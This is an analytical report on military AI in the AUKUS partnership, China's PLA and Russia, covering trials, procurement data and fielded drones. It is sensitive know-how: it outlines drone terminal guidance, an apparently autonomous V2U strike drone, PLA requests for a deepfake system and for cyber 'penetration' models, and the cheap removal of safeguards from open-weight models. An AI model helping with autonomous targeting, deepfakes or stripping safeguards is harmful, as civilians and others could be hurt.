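Late in 2025, more than 200 people tested about 30 systems on Australia's east coast as part of Maritime Big Play, the partners' series of experiments with uncrewed systems at sea. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reports that an Australian one-way-attack drone hit a target at range and that engineers tried new payloads on the Speartooth, another large Australian undersea vehicle. Companies adjusted their equipment during the exercise, which helps development but also means the systems were not yet ready for ordinary crews.

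The March 2026 experiment on Salisbury Plain, in southern England, returned to land warfare. The partners flew drones and passed mission and sensor data through a shared command hub in near real time. In July all three navies tested underwater surveillance equipment in Exercise Lanternfish (Naval Today, *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech*, 2026).

RIMPAC, a 34-nation exercise off Hawaii, took place the same month. Naval Today's *Australia and US test subsea and seabed warfare capabilities* (2026) mentions only Australian and American personnel in the AUKUS part of the exercise. An autonomous vehicle and a remotely operated one searched a section of the sea together, and an acoustic relay called Rock Lobster linked Australian and American underwater communications. Justin Dinale, who leads Australian work on communications for maritime robots, said RIMPAC had helped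 the team find ways to improve communication with partners' systems, which implies that the links still need work.

The latest Maritime Big Play took place off San Diego in October 2026. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) describes two British contributions. One predicts how well sound will carry messages in a given stretch of water. The other assigns tasks among a fleet of undersea vehicles so they can cooperate with fewer instructions from a human-run command centre. Australia sent some of its new payloads.

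All of these trials count as experiments on the five-step scale. The partners have gone from testing a few drones in 2023 to testing dozens of systems in more realistic conditions, but they have published very little about how well the systems worked.

### Why sharing models and data is hard

The AUKUS militaries cannot simply copy an AI model from one drone to another. A model trained on images from one country's camera may perform poorly with a camera that has a different resolution or records infrared. The receiving drone also needs a processor that can run the model and software that can read its output. If one force labels an object "launcher" and another uses separate labels for rocket artillery and air defence, someone has to match the two sets of labels before a shared map makes sense.

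The U.S. Army reports that incompatible data formats often hinder the integration of counter-drone systems. The United States and Britain have signed a declaration of intent to set a common standard for these systems. Ocean News' *AUKUS Nations to Build on Uncrewed and Autonomous Technology Successes from 2025* lists a shared approach to command-and-control software among the goals for Maritime Big Play in 2026.

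Secrecy is a separate obstacle to joint work. A navy's recordings of submarines show which ones it has followed and how well its sensors detect them. A model trained on those recordings may reveal some of the same information to anyone who studies the model closely. Each country therefore has to decide what it can release, to whom and on which networks, even when the partners trust each other.

Safety checks can slow the exchange of updated models. British rules require continuing assurance whenever someone modifies a model, which includes retraining it in flight. The partners could agree in advance on limits within which a model may change, or on a short set of tests that every update must pass. Otherwise a British commander would have to rely on an update that an American or Australian team made an hour earlier, without knowing whether it had made the model worse at recognising something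 else. Ownership can also slow the exchange. CSIS found that Britain's standard contracts do not properly cover training data or model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so the ministry may not always have the right to pass a supplier's model to an ally.

Communication is the main limit for undersea vehicles. Acoustic messages are slow and can fail as temperature and salinity change, so a vehicle cannot receive a large new AI model during a mission. Crews have to load the model beforehand or wait until the vehicle surfaces. Compatibility before departure therefore matters more for undersea vehicles than for aerial drones.

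### Licence-free trade and its exceptions

Until 2024, companies needed export licences or permits to move much of their military technology among the three countries. American rules were especially burdensome because they could apply to technical data and advice as well as finished equipment. Reforms that took effect in September 2024 let approved companies, universities and research bodies in the three countries trade most military and dual-use technology without individual licences.

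David Nockels, who runs Pillar II in the Australian Department of Defence, said in the department's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* in June 2026 that about 620 Australian organisations had registered under the reform and had filed nearly 2,500 notices of intended transfers to Britain and the United States. He said licence-free exports from Australia had passed A$460 million. These figures are good evidence that companies use the new system, but they do not show how much of the trade involved AI or how much would have happened anyway with a licence.

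Some technologies remain on an excluded list, which Nockels called a continuing barrier. Australia was lobbying Congress to use the 2027 defence policy bill to ease the treatment of items under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states to limit the spread of missiles and long-range drones. The agreement matters for Pillar II because it covers some large uncrewed aircraft. In May the three defence ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to shorten the excluded list, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting* (2026).

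Even with a licence exemption, a company also needs security clearances for its engineers and a computer network that the other governments accept. Industry has told officials that differing cyber security standards are among the most pressing barriers. These differences could matter most for small AI companies, which may lack the staff to deal with three accreditation systems.

### The first signature project

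The three defence ministers announced the undersea payload project on 30 May 2026. Its intended missions include surveillance, strike, supply, mine countermeasures, hunting submarines, and protecting seabed cables and pipelines. The project also covers shared standards and common control systems, according to the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026).

The work has two phases. In the first, each country develops its own payloads for a different type of effect, which the others can buy and fit to their own vehicles. In the second, the three countries develop and produce payloads together. Interchangeable payloads are a sensible goal because the countries do not need to agree on one vehicle. For example, an Australian Ghost Shark could carry a British sensor if the connectors, power supply and software match.

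Deliveries start in 2027, which is less ambitious than it seems because the first ones may come largely from work that would have gone ahead without the signature project. Nockels said Australia would focus first on payloads that its national programme was already considering, and the partners had not settled the final list as of June. The ministers gave no date for the second phase, which is to deliver the truly joint products.

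Marles, the Australian defence minister, said the three countries were putting in "real money", but the ministers' statement gave no total. Australia will pay its share from its ordinary defence investment programme. The separate prizes for companies are small. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reports that three Australian-based companies shared A$6.2 million for undersea communications and control. That is less than half of one per cent of the cost of the Ghost Shark purchase. Britain awarded £3 million to four companies.

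### Has Pillar II delivered?

*Impact and effort* (January 2026), a policy brief from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, reports a growing view among experts and industry that Pillar II is a "solution in search of a problem", with an agenda too broad to produce the quick results governments wanted. The centre is more positive and credits the partners with real progress on export controls, procurement rules and interoperability. But it wants them to concentrate on countering China's advantage in numbers, building command networks that can survive attack, and supplying forces under fire.

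One of its proposals is an AUKUS version of Replicator. This would spread production across three countries, which could help in a long war. But Replicator struggled with software to coordinate drones from different makers, and adding two more militaries would make that problem harder.

By December the signature project had given Pillar II a narrower focus, and criticism had shifted towards what happens after trials. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published Bryce Barros's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* in 2026. Barros argues that the partners should start from a shared military problem and check whether existing equipment or new tactics could solve it before they turn to new technology. He would judge Pillar II by how well systems meet agreed requirements and how long they take to reach their first users. The sonobuoy software shows why the second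 measure is useful. In December 2023 ministers announced the plan to put it on P-8As, and it first flew in an exercise about 19 months later. That is quick for military equipment, but the governments have not said publicly that the software is now in routine use on patrols.

Nockels said the charge that Pillar II had delivered nothing "could not be further from the truth", and that much of the work is classified. His account is plausible, particularly for submarine detection and electronic warfare, where publicity would help an opponent. But outsiders cannot check it, and the classified work could include failures as well as successes.

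Nockels's defence of the funding arrangements is stronger. To critics who ask where the Pillar II contracts are, he answers that officials deliberately put the work into existing national programmes because separate innovation schemes often end without a military buyer. A system in the navy's budget has someone who wants it and can pay for its upkeep. But hardly any spending is labelled Pillar II, so it is difficult to tell what the partnership has added. Nockels also claims that the partners develop technology faster together than any of them could alone. The public evidence does not support this yet. The Ghost Shark came from an Australian programme with Anduril, and it is reaching the navy before any publicly known jointly developed vehicle or payload.

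The critics are right that no jointly developed AI system is publicly known to be in regular service. The trade reform is an achievement, though, and the trials have probably exposed many faults that would have been dangerous to discover in a war. Deliveries in 2027 will test Pillar II better than another exercise would. If Australian sailors can fit a British or American payload to a Ghost Shark, maintain it and use it on patrol, Pillar II will have put into service a capability that depends on the partnership.

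## China: the doctrine of intelligentised warfare and what has been fielded

In the Pacific, the AUKUS states plan mainly against China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Chinese leaders have made AI central to their account of how war is changing, but they publish much less than the AUKUS governments about what AI their units use. Some of the best evidence available to outsiders comes from PLA notices inviting companies to bid for work.

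### The third phase of modernisation

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation supplies ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatisation connects them through sensors, data links and computer networks. Intelligentisation adds AI. The PLA uses the term "intelligentised warfare" for war in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons throughout.

For example, a mechanised force looking for an enemy ship sends a destroyer to search with its own radar. In an informatised force, a satellite finds the ship and a data link carries the ship's position to a distant missile battery. An intelligentised force would use software to compare satellite images with sonar and radio signals, predict the ship's course and recommend which battery should fire.

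The idea entered official policy in 2017. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI development plan that called for AI to support command, war-gaming and defence equipment. In October Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th Congress to speed up military intelligentisation. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) traces the idea through the 2019 defence white paper and the five-year plan for 2021–2025, which called for the military to "accelerate integrated development" of all three phases. The party's proposals for the current plan (2026–2030) kept this formula.

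Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, called intelligentisation a rare chance to "overtake on the curve". The hope is that new technology will let China pass the United States without first matching its older strengths. But the PLA has not published official guidance on how AI fits into its warfighting concepts, and Bresnick considers its definitions deliberately vague. Intelligentised warfare is well established as stated policy, but outsiders cannot compare it in detail with what units do.

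### System confrontation

PLA theorists describe modern war as "system confrontation", a contest between whole networks of sensors, communications, commanders, weapons and supplies. They aim to win it through "system destruction warfare", paralysing the enemy by striking the points on which the rest of its network depends. An American aircraft carrier, for example, relies on satellites, radar aircraft, tankers and data links. Blinding the satellites or jamming the links could take the carrier out of the fight without sinking it.

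In a newer concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", AI helps the PLA find and strike weak points in the enemy's network. This is why the PLA's interest in AI centres on sensing, data fusion and targeting. The theory also implies that a PLA dependent on AI and networks would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

### How a civilian model or chip reaches a military unit

China's state-owned arms companies have struggled to develop the technology that intelligentisation needs, so the PLA also looks to civilian firms and universities under a policy called military-civil fusion. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and under Xi it became a main part of defence policy. Officials now use the term less in public, but *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025)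 finds that the goals have not changed.

A Chinese military unit can obtain a civilian language model without any sale by the company that trained it. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The unit publishes a notice describing the tool it wants, and companies bid. The winner can download a model, adapt it to military documents and install it on servers with no internet connection.

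The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) examined contracts for DeepSeek-based tools and found that private companies won most of them. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that may do classified work. Its computers run mainly on Huawei processors and AI chips.

The PLA also wants American chips, despite US export controls. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reports hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 processors to model, with help from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, how objects appear to radar-type and infrared sensors. Another unit sought time on a supercomputer whose owner could supply Nvidia chips, so the unit would not have had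 to import any. The notices do not show how many of these requests suppliers met. Many other notices require Chinese hardware.

Chinese military researchers have also trained their own systems on the outputs of American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This technique, called distillation, lets a smaller model copy some of a larger one's abilities.

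Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, won 15 AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The contracts included work on tracking fast-moving targets and on a maritime "kill web", a network linking sensors to weapons at sea.

### Who wins the contracts

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has produced the largest public studies of PLA purchasing. An early study, published in 2021, used 343 contract notices from April to November 2020 to estimate that the PLA spent roughly as much on AI as the US military. That estimate is now old and was based on a small sample.

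McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. An award notice names the winner of a contract, so it is stronger evidence than a request. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice.

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners' contracts | Known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that report no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | about $170,000 |
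| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | about $161,000 |
| State-owned companies | not listed here | $242.9 million | about $747,000 |

State-owned companies still won the most money. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars and software for drone swarms, led with 90 contracts. The most successful company without declared state ownership was iFlytek Digital, with 20, including one for a decision-support system. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and a fifth more, 1,249, in the same months of 2024.

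The 2,090 notices that gave a price added up to only $535.5 million over two years, less than half the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract. The notices do not include secret contracts, and the PLA has traditionally bought major weapons from state companies without open competition. The private companies' large share of public awards is therefore weak evidence of their share of Chinese military AI as a whole.

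### What the PLA asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. Many concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. PLA units wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, help torpedoes home in, combine readings from different sensors to follow ships, and help missiles pick out a target from background clutter. Other requests were for algorithms to calculate satellite orbits. These requests fit system destruction warfare well, because American submarines and satellites are among the strengths China would most need to counter in a war over Taiwan.

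Requests for command software were also common. One unit sought a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted programs that would search news and social media to predict political events. Another request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, from which operators could make false recordings of people.

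Many notices gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues interpret the short deadlines and low prices as signs of prototyping. Prototyping allows the PLA to try many ideas cheaply and drop those that fail, much as the Pentagon hopes to do. But many notices also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out new companies.

The researchers could not tell which projects succeeded, how well the products worked or whether units adopted them. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes data storage and virtual reality, and some of the requests for "algorithms" to track satellites may involve ordinary orbital mechanics. The 9,000 requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants and of widespread experimentation, but they do not prove that any unit can use the results in combat.

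### DeepSeek, Qwen and other language models

Chinese military units have sought commercial language models since at least October 2024, when one asked for GLM, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on a military office network. Dozens of procurement notices mentioned DeepSeek in the six months before the Jamestown Foundation published its study, though this is a small number for a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day.

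In August 2025 a Chinese military unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Another unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command a "cluster" of uncrewed vehicles. A third wanted the model for propaganda and "psychological attack". *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the military also explored using Chinese models to write medical records and to develop software on isolated networks.

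In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint investigation that covers several of these purchases. They found that in January 2026 the PLA had sought servers for an "intelligent command" system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. Another notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise attack and defence, and asked for "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). They also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters. The committees took this, with "moderate confidence", as a sign that Zhipu had a line of contact with the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

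Open-weight models may help the PLA soonest in cyber operations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A military hacking unit could use such a model almost as soon as it was released, whereas a drone swarm needs aircraft, radios and trained crews as well as software.

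### Displayed, tested and fielded

Uncrewed systems featured prominently in the military parade in Beijing in September 2025. They included ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade revealed little about how much these systems can do without an operator.

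The GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed attack aircraft, has the longest public history. China first showed it in the 2019 parade. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released video of a GJ-11 flying with two types of crewed fighter. The footage is evidence of flight testing with crewed aircraft, but it does not show whether the GJ-11 chose its own course, followed a planned route or obeyed an operator.

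The TB-001, a medium-sized armed drone, is in service. The PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan, though a remote crew could carry out these missions with little AI. Its maker, Sichuan Tengden, reports no state ownership, and McFaul and colleagues consider the drone one of the first complete weapon systems that the PLA is known to have bought from such a company.

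| System | Public evidence | Furthest stage shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ground and underwater vehicles in the 2025 parade | Display in Beijing | Displayed |
| Norinco P60, a support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek | Manufacturer's unveiling in February 2025 | Displayed |
| Armed robot dogs | State media images of military drills | Tested |
| GJ-11 | Parade, then air force video with crewed jets | Tested |
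| TB-001 | Surveillance missions near Japan and Taiwan | Fielded |

State-owned Norinco's P60 vehicle can travel at 50 kilometres an hour and perform combat-support tasks autonomously, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. These claims were made at a launch, and no known trial with troops has confirmed them. China's robot dogs are further along, but mainly as individual machines. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them.

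Whether the PLA has fielded swarms is even less clear. Chinese companies advertise drones that fly in swarms, and the PLA has funded related research, such as a Harbin Engineering University project on how a group of underwater vehicles can reassign its tasks. A convincing test would show the swarm continuing its mission after jamming and losses. Public evidence points to experiments and small purchases but does not establish that any regular unit fights with autonomous swarms.

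### The Information Support Force

In April 2024, Xi dissolved the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which had overseen space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare since the reforms of 2015. Three new forces replaced it: the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission.

The Information Support Force builds and runs the networks that carry data between the services. An AI system that combines a navy sonar recording with a satellite image must receive both quickly and in a format it can read. Commanders also need the link to survive jamming and cyber attack. Giving one organisation this job addresses an obstacle to intelligentised warfare.

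This change comes closer than any other Chinese evidence to the fifth step, which covers doctrine, training and organisation. But the new force is responsible for networks in general, and its creation does not prove that AI tools run on them. The dissolution of the previous force after only eight years also suggests that the earlier arrangement had disappointed Xi. Reorganisation can slow the work for a time, as staff move and offices renegotiate who controls which data.

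### Problems that Chinese authors describe

Chinese specialists are often more sceptical than the parade suggests. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, 59 of which discussed obstacles. Most of the specialists believed the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an exaggeration.

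Data was a main concern. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others wrote that the services could not easily share data or find out what the rest of the PLA held. China has not fought a war since 1979, so its developers lack combat data and rely on exercises that are smaller and less intense than real fighting. A model trained on predictable exercises may fail against an enemy that uses decoys and jamming. Data from foreign wars and better simulations could reduce this problem, but more computing power would not solve it.

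The authors also doubted that the PLA's testing was rigorous enough to reveal such failures, and many did not trust the machines. They worried about AI that could not explain its recommendations, broke down in unfamiliar conditions or attacked friendly forces. Some feared that an unreliable system could start or escalate a war. These articles predate the spread of large language models, but similar complaints appear in later Chinese work. Researchers cited by the Jamestown Foundation found that DeepSeek models sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and that many evaluations used too few tests to be reliable.

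The enthusiasts' evidence also deserves caution. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology say DeepSeek used about 40 per cent less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's energy use, so the comparison depends on estimates. Other Chinese authors recommend DeepSeek's V3 model for small drones because it is more compact than its R1 model. The full versions of both are the same size and far too large to run on board a small drone, which could run only much smaller models derived from them.

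The PLA has long had doubts about its officers. Its own press complains of the "five incapables", a slogan about officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Probasco and colleagues argue that decision-support systems appeal to the PLA partly as a remedy. But an officer who cannot judge a situation is poorly equipped to notice when the software's assessment is wrong. AI may therefore improve routine staff work while making rare errors more dangerous.

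Centralised command adds another difficulty. In PLA units a commander shares authority with a political commissar, and party committees take important decisions collectively. Faster software saves little time if officers must still wait for approval from above. AI could let junior officers act on their own information, or it could give leaders in Beijing a closer view of every unit and more reason to intervene. Xi's emphasis on party control makes closer oversight more likely.

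### The purges

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. That left the commission with only Xi and one of the six men he had appointed to it in 2022, Zhang Shengmin, a discipline official who has never commanded troops in the field. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) argues that Xi's distrust of his commanders caused both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI.

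Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA's official newspaper. The number that gave a human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI grew almost as fast, from 967 articles to 2,513. Lim counted keywords, and the newspaper prints only what the PLA approves. The figures therefore establish the PLA's official position but not how officers would behave in a war.

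The 2017 plan and the notices of 2023 and 2024 came before the removal of Zhang and Liu, so the purges did not create the demand for command AI. They could still make AI more attractive to Xi, since software has no political loyalties. But the PLA has lost people who could have judged whether a machine's plan made sense, and their successors may hesitate to overrule a system that Xi favours. The purges may also delay purchases if officials become afraid to sign contracts. CSET's published counts end in December 2024, so they cannot show whether this has happened.

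### Is China ahead?

The case that China leads in some uncrewed combat systems depends on the range of its designs and its capacity to build them. China displayed the GJ-11 almost six years before the first American collaborative combat aircraft flew. Its navy's new assault ship, the *Sichuan*, has an electromagnetic catapult that could launch large drones. Chinese factories also dominate the world market for small drones, and the PLA can draw on that industry in a long war. The American Replicator programme, by contrast, struggled to deliver even its first few thousand systems.

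A lead in designs does not necessarily mean a lead in technology, though. The US Navy landed an experimental uncrewed jet, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier in 2013 but later dropped the programme. If China is ahead in this class of aircraft, it is partly because it continued developing them.

Other analysts believe China has shown more equipment than it is able to use. Experts told Euronews, in *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026), that the true extent of Chinese military AI remained unclear despite the public demonstrations. The PLA is not known to have used AI in war in a way comparable to the use of Maven in Iran, and its own specialists describe poor data and weak testing. China probably leads in the variety of large uncrewed combat aircraft it has shown, but there is no good public evidence that it leads in connecting them to commanders, crewed aircraft and targeting networks,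 as the doctrine requires.

### How far each use has gone

| Use | Furthest step with good evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor data and proposing targets | Funded purchase | Named units that use the software, and any figures on accuracy |
| Autonomy in uncrewed systems | Funded purchase; some uncrewed aircraft are fielded, but their autonomy is unclear | Proof that regular units rely on autonomous functions |
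| Planning and command | Funded purchase, mostly of prototypes | Evidence that commanders use the tools in large exercises |
| Logistics, maintenance and office work | Funded purchase, with language models in pilot projects | Numbers of users, and evidence of better results |

These ratings are minimums, and the true rating is probably higher for at least one use. The most likely is targeting software, because the PLA has bought it from many suppliers for years and has strong reasons to hide how well it works.

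## Russia: adopting AI under wartime pressure

Russia has more than four years of recent combat data, which Chinese specialists complain the PLA lacks. The data comes from a large-scale war against an enemy that can change its drones and radio frequencies within weeks. But Russia has less money than China or the United States, and no published doctrine as broad as China's doctrine of intelligentised warfare. Its most useful military AI so far is narrow, mainly small image-recognition programs that help cheap drones hit targets their pilots have chosen.

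### What the war selected

Before 2022, Russia's plans favoured large, ambitious machines. One showpiece was the Uran-9, an armed robotic ground vehicle, but its operators repeatedly lost contact with it during trials in Syria in 2018. The defence ministry also planned an AI department, which was operating by August 2022. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt promised a combat drone called Grom that would direct up to ten smaller aircraft and reassign their tasks in flight. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) found no evidence that such a swarm ever reached the front. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

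The army's digital command network, the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, did little better. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, the army tested it in a 2016 exercise and had moved it into production by 2018. Units then reported unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming.

The war favoured cheap drones like the Molniya, a small fixed-wing attack drone that civilian engineers and volunteers first built in garages from foam and plywood. Reports of its use at the front began in May 2024, and the state later paid for mass production. The first version reportedly cost about $300, and a version with better optics and a satellite link about $5,000. A Lancet, the best-known Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles before it dives on a target), costs roughly $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about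 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy commander of Russia's new drone branch, says uncrewed aircraft carry out up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions. Most of these drones still have a human pilot, so the figure measures Russia's dependence on drones rather than on AI. The drones use AI mainly when the pilot's radio link fails.

### How terminal guidance works

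The pilot of an ordinary attack drone needs two radio signals, one carrying video from the drone and one carrying commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the receivers cannot pick out the signals. Jamming is most effective near the target, where the drone is far from its pilot and may be close to a jammer. As the drone descends, hills and buildings can also block the signals.

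Terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch, which Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, puts at several hundred metres. In a simple system it works as follows:

1. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks the software onto it.
2. A computer on the drone searches each new video frame for the same object.
3. The computer measures how far the object has drifted from the aiming point and corrects the drone's course.
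4. If the radio link fails, the computer repeats the second and third steps until impact.

Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes an estimate that Ukrainian drones with AI aids often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. No comparable Russian figure is public, but a similar reduction would explain why a producer of $300 drones pays for a camera and a processor.

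According to Bondar, the Molniya's software follows contrast and movement and does not classify its target. Smoke or shade can therefore break the lock, or the lock can shift to a more conspicuous object nearby. The software cannot distinguish a tank from a good decoy, or detect that soldiers beside a vehicle are surrendering. The pilot makes those judgements before locking on and cannot reverse them once the link is lost. Because a person selects the target, a Molniya used in this way is not an autonomous weapon system.

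Russia also counters jamming in ways that do not rely on autonomy. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect but which adds weight and limits range. Russian forces also use mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals, and are looking for a substitute for the Starlink satellite service, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. These methods keep a pilot in control until impact, so heavy jamming does not always lead an army to adopt autonomy.

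Jamming disrupts satellite navigation earlier in the flight. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone navigates by comparing camera images with a stored map. An operator still chooses its target.

### Lancet, Shahed and V2U

The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, says improved neural networks help it recognise targets and strike their weak points. A Lancet operator has described switching on a feature called "Ira" that finishes the attack. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA sells for civilian work such as monitoring energy infrastructure. Ukrainian examiners found an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer suited to AI, in one of ZALA's reconnaissance drones. But when ZALA publicised a Lancet strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a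 person had probably steered the Lancet to the end.

Evidence that Russia is adding AI to the Shahed-136, an Iranian long-range attack drone that it builds as the Geran-2, has grown firmer. Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia’s plan to build autonomous drone swarms* reports a December 2024 claim by Ukrainian military sources that Russia was doing so. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and radio control to 19 June 2025. Because the drone had radio control, a person may have been watching through the camera and choosing the target. Examiners have also recovered a more powerful Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, from a Shahed. Frontliner describes the newer Geran-4 as able to find and strike targets by itself, but this remains unconfirmed.

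The V2U drone is the strongest evidence that Russia has fielded an autonomous weapon. It has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres and carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Its Nvidia Jetson Orin computing module sits on a Chinese circuit board and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition network. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other link to an operator. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system" and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

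Nobody could redirect the drone after launch because it had no modem. It probably chose its own target, since it carried a camera, a processor and a trained network, but the missing modem alone does not prove this, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no modem either. The evidence for swarming is weaker. V2Us have flown in groups of six or seven with distinctive markings on their wings, and Bondar infers that they may recognise one another by sight. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. However, V2Us still carried modems that summer, so an operator may have been involved.

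The V2U is probably an autonomous weapon system, and Russia has probably used it in combat, but the number built is not publicly known. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found no true autonomy on the battlefield. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said both sides had the capability but did not use it widely.

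### Software at the front

Early in the war, Russian units improvised with civilian programs. They used AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, to plan attacks, and Discord, a chat service for gamers, to share live drone video. In 2024 the Russian authorities banned Discord. In early 2025 a version of AlpineQuest containing spyware circulated among the troops and leaked their locations.

Domestic software has replaced some of these tools. The most widespread is Glaz/Groza, which appeared in trial form in early 2024 and was in routine use by August 2025, according to CSIS. A drone pilot marks a target with one click, and Glaz works out its coordinates from the drone's position. Groza then calculates how to aim the guns. After the first shell lands, the pilot marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. This cuts the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes. Most of the gain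 comes from ordinary geometry, stored firing tables and a data link, so the success of Glaz/Groza is weak evidence about Russia's AI capability.

Svod, a larger system, gathers satellite data, aerial photographs and intelligence reports for front-line commanders. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced it in August 2025. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минобороны РФ* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the "Centre" grouping, one of six wartime commands, had used it for ten months, and that the ministry says Svod uses AI. The grouping's commander told Belousov that users had only praise for the system, but he was speaking to his minister in public, so this is weak evidence of how well it works.

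Russian outlets disagree on how far Svod's rollout has gone since then. Life.ru's *Систему «СВОД» внедрили во все группировки российских войск* (2026) reports that all six groupings have used its services since September. RIA Novosti's *В зоне СВО испытали цифровую систему взаимодействия и осведомленности* (2026), published the same day, says the system was "tested" in all six. On the five-step scale, the first description could mean fielding and the second an experiment. Khomyakov's *Russia’s Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* (2026) reports that Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin plans to add users and services, so the rollout is incomplete. Svod is probably in regular use in the Centre grouping and at an earlier stage elsewhere.

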